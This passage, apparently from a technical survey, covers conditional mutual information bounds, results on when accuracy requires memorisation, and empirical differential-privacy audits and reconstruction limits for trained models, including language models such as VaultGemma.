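As with the erasure channel, mutual information can be infinite when records are continuous. Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, avoid this by giving each record a decoy. They draw 2n independent records and arrange them in n pairs. For each pair, a fair coin Sᵢ decides which record goes into the training data. The conditional mutual information, or CMI, is what the model reveals about the coins to someone who can see all the pairs:

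CMI = I(S;Y | pairs).

There are only n coins, so the CMI is at most n·ln 2 nats. A learner that reveals one full training record and nothing else has a CMI of ln 2 nats, however large the record is.

The unused records serve as new data, so the CMI also limits overfitting. For losses between 0 and 1,

|E[G]| ≤ √(2·CMI/n).

The proof is similar, with σ = 1 because the difference between two losses in a pair can be anything from −1 to 1.

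Flipping one coin replaces one training record, which produces a neighbouring dataset. Steinke and Zakynthinou show that the CMI is at most n times the largest total variation distance between the distributions of models trained on neighbouring datasets. Approximate DP with ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ limits that distance to 0.05, so the expected gap is at most 32 percentage points. The later bound for secret membership coins, ⅛ε²n + δn·ln 2, also applies here and lowers the limit on the gap to 5 points. This matches the ε/2 limit for pure DP and requires no condition on the size of the records.

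Low CMI, like low mutual information, does not rule out rare but severe failures. A learner that overfits completely with probability p, and otherwise ignores its data, has a CMI of about pn bits. Steinke and Zakynthinou also note that CMI bounds, unlike differential privacy bounds, cannot simply be added together when each analysis depends on the results of earlier ones.

### Good generalisation without privacy

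Low overfitting does not imply either guarantee. Suppose 1,000 people each hold a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the curator publishes the exact mean as a prediction for everyone. The expected squared error is only 0.00017 higher for new people than for those in the data. But an adversary who knows 999 of the numbers can calculate the last one exactly, so the release is not (ε,δ)-DP for any finite ε and any δ below 1.

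The mutual information is infinite. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) explains that this happens when a deterministic learner turns continuous data into a continuous output. Even the CMI is as large as it can be. The 1,000 pairs allow 2^1000 possible training sets, which almost certainly all have different means, so the published mean identifies the whole training set. The bound on the gap is then 1.18, which is useless for a loss that cannot exceed 1.

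*Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (Bu, Zou and Veeravalli, 2019) obtains a useful bound by measuring the information about each record separately. The mean conveys only about 0.0005 nats about one person's number to someone who doesn't know the others, which limits the generalisation gap to 0.016. This works because overfitting depends on how the model relates to each record by itself, whereas an informed adversary exploits how the model relates to all the records together.

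Rounding the mean to 64 bits caps the mutual information at 44 nats and the expected gap at 15 percentage points. The rounding barely affects the informed adversary, who can still recover the last number to about 16 decimal places.

A learner can also publish some of its training data and still generalise. A support vector machine, for instance, defines its classifier by a few training examples. Steinke and Zakynthinou prove that if k of the n training examples determine the model, the CMI is at most k·ln(2n). They also prove that a learner with no training errors has an expected error of at most 3·CMI/n on new data. If five of 10,000 examples determine the model, this bound is 1.5%, so the model hardly overfits even though it reveals five people's data in full.

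The mean is the simplest solution to a stochastic convex optimisation problem, in which a learner minimises an average convex loss over an unknown distribution. Idan Attias and others proved in 2024 that for some such problems every sufficiently accurate learner must have a large CMI. *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (2026) builds on their result and shows that these learners must memorise enough to allow membership inference and even full reconstruction of training records. *An Accuracy-Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information* (2026) extends this trade-off between accuracy and CMI to a narrower measure, which counts only what the difference between the losses in each pair reveals.

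### Learning a threshold

Sometimes a learner has to reveal information even about a very simple rule. A threshold classifier labels a whole number from 1 to N as 0 if it is below some k, and as 1 otherwise. Bassily and colleagues consider learners that always output a threshold and never misclassify a training example. They prove that for every such learner there is a data distribution under which the model reveals at least on the order of

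(log log N)/n² bits.

The proof by Bassily and colleagues uses training sets that contain many copies of the number 1, plus one number i labelled 0 and one larger number j labelled 1. The learner must put its threshold above i and no higher than j. They arrange its choices in a table with a row for each i and a column for each j, and show by induction that some row or column contains at least about ½·log₂N different thresholds. If it is a row, they fix i and draw j at random from the columns where the thresholds differ, so j can be identified from the model. A training set of this form occurs with probability on the order of 1/n², which explains the denominator. *A Direct Sum Result for the Information Complexity of Learning* (2018) removes the denominator using the fact that a learner gains nothing from the order of the examples.

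For 64-bit numbers, log₂log₂N is only 6, so the bound has little effect in practice. It matters in principle because it grows without limit as N does, even though thresholds are easy to learn over any domain. CMI does not have this problem. Steinke and Zakynthinou describe a threshold learner with no training errors whose CMI stays below a constant however large N is.

The consequences for private learning are limited because no learner of this type can satisfy pure DP anyway. Under pure DP, any output that is possible for one dataset is possible for every dataset, including datasets that the output misclassifies. Approximate DP allows threshold learning, but Bassily and colleagues cite a proof that the number of examples must grow at least in proportion to log*N, the number of times one must take the logarithm of N before the result drops to 1 or below. It is 5 for 64-bit numbers but infinite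 for an infinite domain.

A learner can also reveal very little information without being private. A point function labels one value 1 and all others 0. Bassily and colleagues' learner picks at random among the point functions that fit the training data, and reveals at most 2 bits about that data, whatever the distribution. It is not private, because it always publishes the value labelled 1 if that value occurs in the training data. The information is low because it is measured for someone who already knows the data distribution, and therefore which value is labelled 1. Any pure DP learner that outputs a point function, by contrast, needs more and more examples as the domain grows.

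### When accuracy requires memorisation

Brown, Bun and colleagues prove a far larger lower bound in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (2020). In one of their tasks, the data come from as many clusters as there are training examples, and each example is a string of d bits. Each cluster fixes the bits at a small random set of positions, and the other bits are random. The learner must identify which cluster a new string belongs to. With 1,000 clusters and d = 10,000, a cluster fixes only a few hundred positions.

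About 37% of the training examples are the only ones from their cluster. Nothing in such an example shows which of its bits the cluster fixed, so the learner can't discard the others. Brown and colleagues prove that any learner whose error is within a small constant of the best possible must satisfy

I(X;Y | P) ≥ c·nd bits,

where P is the data distribution and c is a positive constant. Conditioning on P means that the adversary already knows which positions each cluster fixes. The bound therefore counts only information about the particular training examples, most of which is irrelevant to the task.

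Their second task resembles language modelling. Each group has a random reference string, each example is the beginning of that string up to a random point, and the model must predict the next bit. A new question can concern any position, so a learner with only one example from a group has to keep almost all of it. For d = 1,000 and an error within one percentage point of the best possible, the model must contain about 430 of the 500 bits in an average example. If the examples contain random errors, the learner has to keep those too.

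Private learners cannot retain this much. Given P, the records are independent, so the per-record limits add up. Even at ε = 8, pure DP allows at most 4.9 nats, or about 7 bits, per record, whereas an accurate learner must keep a fixed fraction of 10,000 bits. Brown and colleagues show that the conflict remains if ε grows like ln n, and also under approximate DP unless δ is fairly large. Earlier work showed that privacy can reduce accuracy. The new point is that the information an accurate learner must keep is probably the most sensitive, since it concerns people who are the only examples of their group.

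Some of this memorisation may not be useful. In a variant with a long tail of extremely rare clusters, many examples come from clusters that will almost certainly never appear again. The learner could ignore these examples with almost no loss of accuracy, but it can't tell them from examples of clusters that will reappear.

A lower bound on information doesn't show that anyone can extract it efficiently. But in a test on synthetic data from the clustering task, simple attacks that only queried the trained models recovered over 97% of the bits in the lone examples.

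### More examples, less memorisation

Brown and colleagues' bound depends on having a single example from many of the clusters. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, study what happens with more examples per cluster. In their main task, the learner receives n points from a cluster with an unknown centre θ in d dimensions, and must distinguish new points in the cluster from unrelated noise. Points in the cluster follow a normal distribution with mean λθ, where λ is proportional to d^(−1/4). With λ at this scale, one example is enough for an error of 1%.

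They prove that any learner with an error below some constant less than ½ must satisfy

I(X;Y | θ) ≥ c·d/n.

The proof uses a stronger form of the data-processing inequality. The model can know about a new point only through the training data, and a new point is only weakly correlated with them. At most a fraction ρ of the information that the model holds about the training data can therefore be information about the new point, where

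ρ = λ⁴n/(1 + λ²(n − 1)).

An accurate classifier needs at least a constant amount of information about the new point, so it must hold about 1/ρ times as much about the training data. Some of this information concerns θ, which the learner is supposed to learn. Feldman and colleagues subtract that part and get a bound proportional to (1 − λ²)/(λ⁴n), which is of order d/n.

For n up to about √d, a simple learner comes within a logarithmic factor of this limit. It averages the training points and keeps only about d/n coordinates. With more data, averaging removes more of each example's peculiarities, so the learner needs fewer coordinates.

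How fast the requirement falls depends on the task. If the points are strings of bits instead of real numbers, it again falls like d/n at first, but it drops almost to zero once n exceeds roughly √d·ln d, because a majority vote on each bit then recovers θ. For clusters that fix some bits and leave the others random, as in Brown and colleagues' task, the requirement falls like d/2^(2n), so each new example cuts it by a factor of four. If a bit differs between two examples, it isn't fixed, so the learner can discard it.

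*Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure Inequalities* (2026) notes that these results differ in kind from lower bounds on CMI, which can never exceed one bit per record. It also cites warnings against interpreting the need for memorisation too broadly.

The bound d/n shows how many examples a private learner needs. Given θ, the records are independent, so an ε-DP learner can reveal at most ⅛ε²n nats about them. This limit reaches c·d/n only if n is at least on the order of √d/ε. With 10,000 dimensions and ε = 0.1, that means roughly 1,000 examples, compared with one for a learner without privacy. Under zCDP the limit is ρn, where ρ is now the privacy parameter, and n must be at least on the order of √(d/ρ).

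Feldman and colleagues extend their bound to mixtures of many clusters, where the clusters with the fewest training examples add the most to the total. They argue by analogy, without a proof, that language models face many problems of this kind, because similar contexts form clusters and many clusters are rare. In the mixtures they analyse, a private learner can be accurate on the common clusters, but not on those with far fewer than √d/ε examples.

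## What attacks on trained models have measured

Every limit so far is an upper bound on what an adversary can learn, while attacks on real models give lower bounds. If an attack tells two neighbouring datasets apart more often than some ε allows, the mechanism does not satisfy differential privacy with that ε. A privacy audit is an attack run to find such a lower bound, usually by someone who controls the training and can plant canaries in the data. Auditors want to know how close a proved ε is to the real leakage, and whether the code does what the proof assumes.

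### From a success rate to a lower bound on ε

The classic audit trains many models, some with a canary and some without it, and an attack guesses which are which. Let t be its true positive rate and f its false positive rate. Since (ε,δ)-DP requires t ≤ e^ε·f + δ,

ε ≥ ln((t − δ)/f).

An attack that detects the canary half the time, with a false positive rate of 1%, implies an ε of at least 3.9.

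The auditor sees only a finite number of guesses, so the calculation must use pessimistic values of t and f. Suppose the attack makes no mistakes on 1,000 models trained with the canary and 1,000 trained without it. At 95% confidence, each error rate could still be as high as 0.37%, so an audit of this size certifies only ε ≥ 5.6 and cannot distinguish ε = 8 from ε = 80.

Auditors can get a stronger lower bound on ε from the same data by assuming that an attack's false positives and false negatives trade off as they would for Gaussian noise. They estimate μ, the distance between the means of two unit-variance normal distributions that are as hard to tell apart as models trained with and without a given record, and convert it to ε. For the perfect attack above, this gives ε ≥ 36 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The bound depends on extrapolating to errors too rare for anyone to have observed. Dorseuil, Annamalai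 and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, consider the Gaussian curve a good approximation for DP-SGD.

### Auditing with one training run

Nobody can afford to train a large model thousands of times. The 2023 audit by Steinke and colleagues needs one run.

1. Choose m canaries and flip a fair coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data.
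2. Train the model once, on the chosen canaries and the ordinary data.
3. Score every canary, for example by how much training reduced the model's loss on it.
4. Guess "in" for the highest scores and "out" for the lowest, and abstain on the rest.
5. Count the correct guesses, and find the largest ε that would make so high a count improbable.

For pure DP, the last step uses the limit on the posterior. The coins are independent, so given the model and the results of the earlier coins, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). The number of correct guesses out of r is therefore no more likely to reach a given level than a binomial count with r trials and success probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε). The auditor does not need to use group privacy, even though all the scores come from one model.

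Suppose 90 of 100 guesses are right. The observed odds of 9:1 would suggest ε = 2.2. But an attacker with an 83.6% chance of being right on each guess would get 90 or more right 5% of the time, so the audit's lower bound on ε is 1.63 at 95% confidence.

The method's lower bound on ε is looser when δ > 0, because an (ε,δ)-DP mechanism might occasionally expose many canaries at once. Allowing for this in effect multiplies δ by hundreds or thousands. Steinke and colleagues give an example with Gaussian noise on 100,000 separate coins, where the true ε is 4.38 at δ = 10⁻⁵ but the best lower bound is 2.68.

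In their main experiment, they trained a WideResNet, an image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 dataset with 5,000 canaries. The auditor saw every training step and could insert artificial gradients, each with a single nonzero coordinate. For models with a proved ε of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the audit gave lower bounds on ε of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5. At ε = 8, the canaries lowered the model's accuracy from 78% to 76%.

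### What corrected audits find

Steinke and colleagues tried several numbers of guesses and reported the best result, which they acknowledged reduces the confidence level. Many other audits choose the attack's threshold in the same way. Dorseuil and colleagues tested this practice in simulations where they knew the true privacy parameter. Lower bounds with a nominal confidence of 95% exceeded the true value in up to 19.4% of audits, so an auditor could wrongly conclude that a correct implementation violates its guarantee.

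They then reran six published audits and computed valid bounds from the same scores. The table gives their averages for a proved ε of 4.

| What the auditor inserts and sees | Original method | Best valid method |
|---|---|---|
| Crafted image; final model | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Artificial gradients; every step | 3.11 | 1.84 |
| Artificial gradients; every step; one run | 2.04 | 1.67 |
| The same run with a Gaussian analysis | 2.69 | 2.13 |
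| Crafted image and worst-case initial weights; final model | 3.47 | 2.74 |
| Artificial gradients; initial and final model | 3.31 | 3.01 |

The method in the first row was already valid, and the new one only uses the data better. In the other rows, part of the drop occurs because the valid methods are conservative, erring far less often than their confidence level allows.

The design of the audit in the first row also capped its result. The auditor inserted four copies of the image and divided the measured ε by four. With 800 models on each side and 99% confidence, even a perfect attack would have certified an ε of only about 1.2.

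*How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) distinguishes an audit's validity, meaning that it rarely reports more than the true ε, from its asymptotic tightness, meaning that its estimate approaches the true ε with enough data. Many-run audits can have both properties, but one-run audits of specific algorithms have seemed to lack asymptotic tightness. Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run*, report tight results by modelling the whole trade-off between the two kinds of error. Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, improve the bound for DP-SGD by keeping each canary's numerical signal, which earlier audits reduced to a yes-or-no guess. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) models training as a noisy channel that transmits the coins, and uses information theory to work out when one run is enough.

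### Audits of language models

An auditor of a language model usually plants text, called canaries, and looks only at the finished model. *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (Panda et al., 2025) measured an ε of about 1 in this setting for a model with a proved ε of 4. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, the paper's canaries let an attack identify 49.6% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 4.2% for an earlier approach. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) audited versions of GPT-2 privately fine-tuned on Enron emails at ε = 4 and ε = 8. The measured ε was mostly above 1 when training adjusted all the parameters, but not always under LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters.

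Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, fine-tuned Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on the same emails without differential privacy. For canaries, they used office emails that the model generated at a high sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more common. With ten copies of each canary in the data, the attack perfectly separated 3,000 of the strangest ones from 3,000 that the model had never seen. The most unusual record is not always the most exposed, however. Strings of random tokens were harder to detect because, under LoRA, the model had too little capacity to memorise them.

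Mitchell and colleagues also generated 100,000 synthetic emails from the fine-tuned model and trained a second model on them. Attacks on the second model were weaker than attacks on the original, but they still detected canaries and reconstructed parts of some of them. Publishing only synthetic data therefore still reveals something about the real records.

### Why a large ε often withstands attack

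A privacy proof for DP-SGD covers an adversary who knows every other record, sees every training step and targets the most revealing record possible, whereas real attackers know and see less. Steinke and colleagues' audit gave smaller lower bounds on ε when the auditor could insert only images and see only the final model, and the bounds fell further as the amount of ordinary training data grew.

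Hiding the intermediate steps does not fully explain this. In the last two rows of the table, the auditor never saw those steps but still measured 2.74 and 3.01 out of 4, using worst-case initial weights or artificial gradients. Much of the protection in practice therefore seems to come from ordinary data and initial weights, which the guarantee does not assume.

Some of the gap comes from weak attacks. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) used a better membership attack to raise one-run lower bounds on CIFAR-10 by up to three times. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) instead optimised the planted images and obtained bounds several times higher than those in earlier work.

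Low priors explain why reconstruction fails even where membership inference might succeed. If a record contains a random 64-bit number, ε = 8 can raise the chance of guessing it to at most about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. Most real secrets are easier to guess than a random number. For example, someone who has read the first fifty words of an email can often predict some of the next ten.

### Limits on reconstruction

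In 2022 Balle, Cherubin and Hayes analysed an informed adversary who has a prior for the missing record and succeeds if the guess is close enough to the truth. They showed that such an adversary can partially reconstruct training records from a classifier, and derived limits under several versions of differential privacy. Let p be the prior success rate and s the success rate with the model. Pure DP gives s ≤ e^ε·p. Under ρ-zCDP, processing cannot increase the Rényi divergence, and choosing the best order gives

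s ≤ exp(−(√ln(1/p) − √ρ)²) whenever ln(1/p) > ρ.

Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle later estimated tighter limits for DP-SGD by simulation.

Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, prove one bound for all the risks in their title. Let t(p) be the highest true positive rate that any membership attack can reach with a false positive rate of p. Then any attack with a prior success rate of p satisfies

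s ≤ t(p).

The proof starts by considering the same attack on a model trained without the target's record. That model doesn't depend on the record, so the attack succeeds with probability at most p. For any particular record, someone could use the attack's success to test for membership, so adding the record can raise the probability of success only as far as the function t allows. Because t is concave, the bound still holds after averaging over the adversary's prior.

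For Gaussian noise, t(p) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + μ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and μ = √(2ρ). The table compares the limits for Gaussian noise with ρ ≈ 1.39, which just satisfies (8, 10⁻⁵)-DP. The second column uses the posterior formula for pure DP at the same ε.

| Prior success rate | Pure DP, ε = 8 | zCDP | Full trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.30% | 0.16% | 0.10% |
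| One in 10,000 | 23% | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 96.8% | 39% | 25% |

Much of the apparent danger of ε = 8 therefore comes from summarising Gaussian noise by a single (ε,δ) pair. The unified bound can also be loose. For a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, it allows a success rate of 95%, but the best possible guess is right only 80% of the time. Kulynych and colleagues derive a tighter version for yes-or-no attributes.

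They applied the bound to the state-level tables of the 2020 US census, which satisfy differential privacy with ε = 10.6 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Under a standard analysis, an attack's success rate could rise by more than 99 percentage points over its prior value. An analysis based on Rényi divergence lowers this limit to 73 points, and their analysis lowers it to 52. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify the sentiment of texts, and capped the increase in the probability of reconstruction at 15 percentage points. Their analysis met this cap with less noise than the Rényi analysis required, and the lower noise raised accuracy from 52% to 70%.

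A limit for a particular prior is meaningful only if that prior is chosen honestly. Kulynych and colleagues warn that an organisation could make a release look safe by understating what the adversary already knows.

### VaultGemma and the unit of privacy

VaultGemma is a one-billion-parameter language model that Google trained from the start with DP-SGD. It was the largest open-weight model trained this way when *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) described it. Its privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Private training reduced its performance considerably, and the paper compares its usefulness to that of non-private models from about five years earlier.

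The unit of privacy is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, and two datasets are neighbours if they differ only in that one sequence is blanked out. At ε = 2, an adversary who starts out 50% sure that a particular sequence is in the data can become at most 88.1% sure. A prior of 1% can rise to at most 6.9%, and a prior of one in a million to 7.4 in a million. These limits can fail because δ is positive, but allowing a failure rate of one in a million raises ε only to 2.0001. If the adversary wants to know which of two texts a sequence contains, ε may double to 4, and a 50% prior can then rise to 98.2%.

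The training data contain 13 trillion tokens, or about 12.7 billion sequences, so δ is slightly larger than 1/n. Taken alone, the stated guarantee would permit the mechanism that publishes one random record. Gaussian noise does not fail in that way, and the training settings support a much stronger statement about typical outputs. Steinke and colleagues quote a bound on the Rényi divergence of order 2 for DP-SGD:

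ℓ·ln(1 + q²(e^(1/σ²) − 1)),

for ℓ steps with sampling probability q and noise multiplier σ. VaultGemma took 100,000 steps with σ ≈ 0.614 and an expected batch of 517,989 sequences, which makes q about 0.00004. The divergence is then at most 0.0022, if one ignores the small effect of capping the batch size. By another formula that they quote, an even guess about one sequence's membership is right at most 51.2% of the time.

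All these figures apply to a single sequence, and a person may have written many. An article that spans four sequences has a guarantee of only ε = 8 under group privacy. The data preparation also sampled some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee counts repeated sequences as separate units. A text that appears in seven sequences has ε = 14, which could raise a prior of one in a million to a posterior of 55%. Beyond about a dozen sequences, the general conversion gives no guarantee. A calculation from the training settings would give a stronger guarantee, but it would still require knowing how many sequences each person contributed.

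A curator can group a company's user records by account and make the person the unit of privacy. Kulynych and colleagues consider this infeasible for text from the open web, where information about one person appears in many documents, and regard the document as a more practical unit. Even a perfect grouping by author would leave out what other people have written about someone.

### When an attack finds nothing

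Sinha and colleagues also tested VaultGemma for memorisation. They took about a million samples from the training data, gave the model 50 tokens of each, and compared its continuation with the next 50. They counted exact matches and near matches (those within an edit distance of 10%). Earlier Gemma models, trained without differential privacy, all reproduced some of their data, but VaultGemma reproduced none.

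The formal guarantee already made verbatim recall unlikely for a sequence that occurs once, unless the text was easy to guess. The test is more informative for repeated text, where the guarantee is weak. But zero matches in a million samples show only that the rate is probably below three in a million. If the samples were representative, up to about 38,000 of the 12.7 billion sequences could still be recoverable by the same method. The test also does not measure membership inference, which can succeed against a model that never reproduces its training data verbatim.

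An experiment by Mitchell and colleagues shows how misleading a failed attack can be. They trained a one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 using DP-SGD with so little noise that the formal guarantee was meaningless, with μ in the hundreds even under favourable assumptions. They set a threshold for concern at μ = 1.35, where an attack can detect 75% of members with a false positive rate of 25%. None of the older types of canary reached this threshold, but some of the invented emails used as canaries did, even though the model was trained on only one copy of each.

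A failed attack is more informative if the same attack succeeds against a model trained without noise. The comparison shows that the noise stopped this attack on these canaries, and it makes gross errors less likely, such as code that adds no noise. It still sets no upper limit on ε, because a better attack, or an attack on a more exposed record, could succeed.
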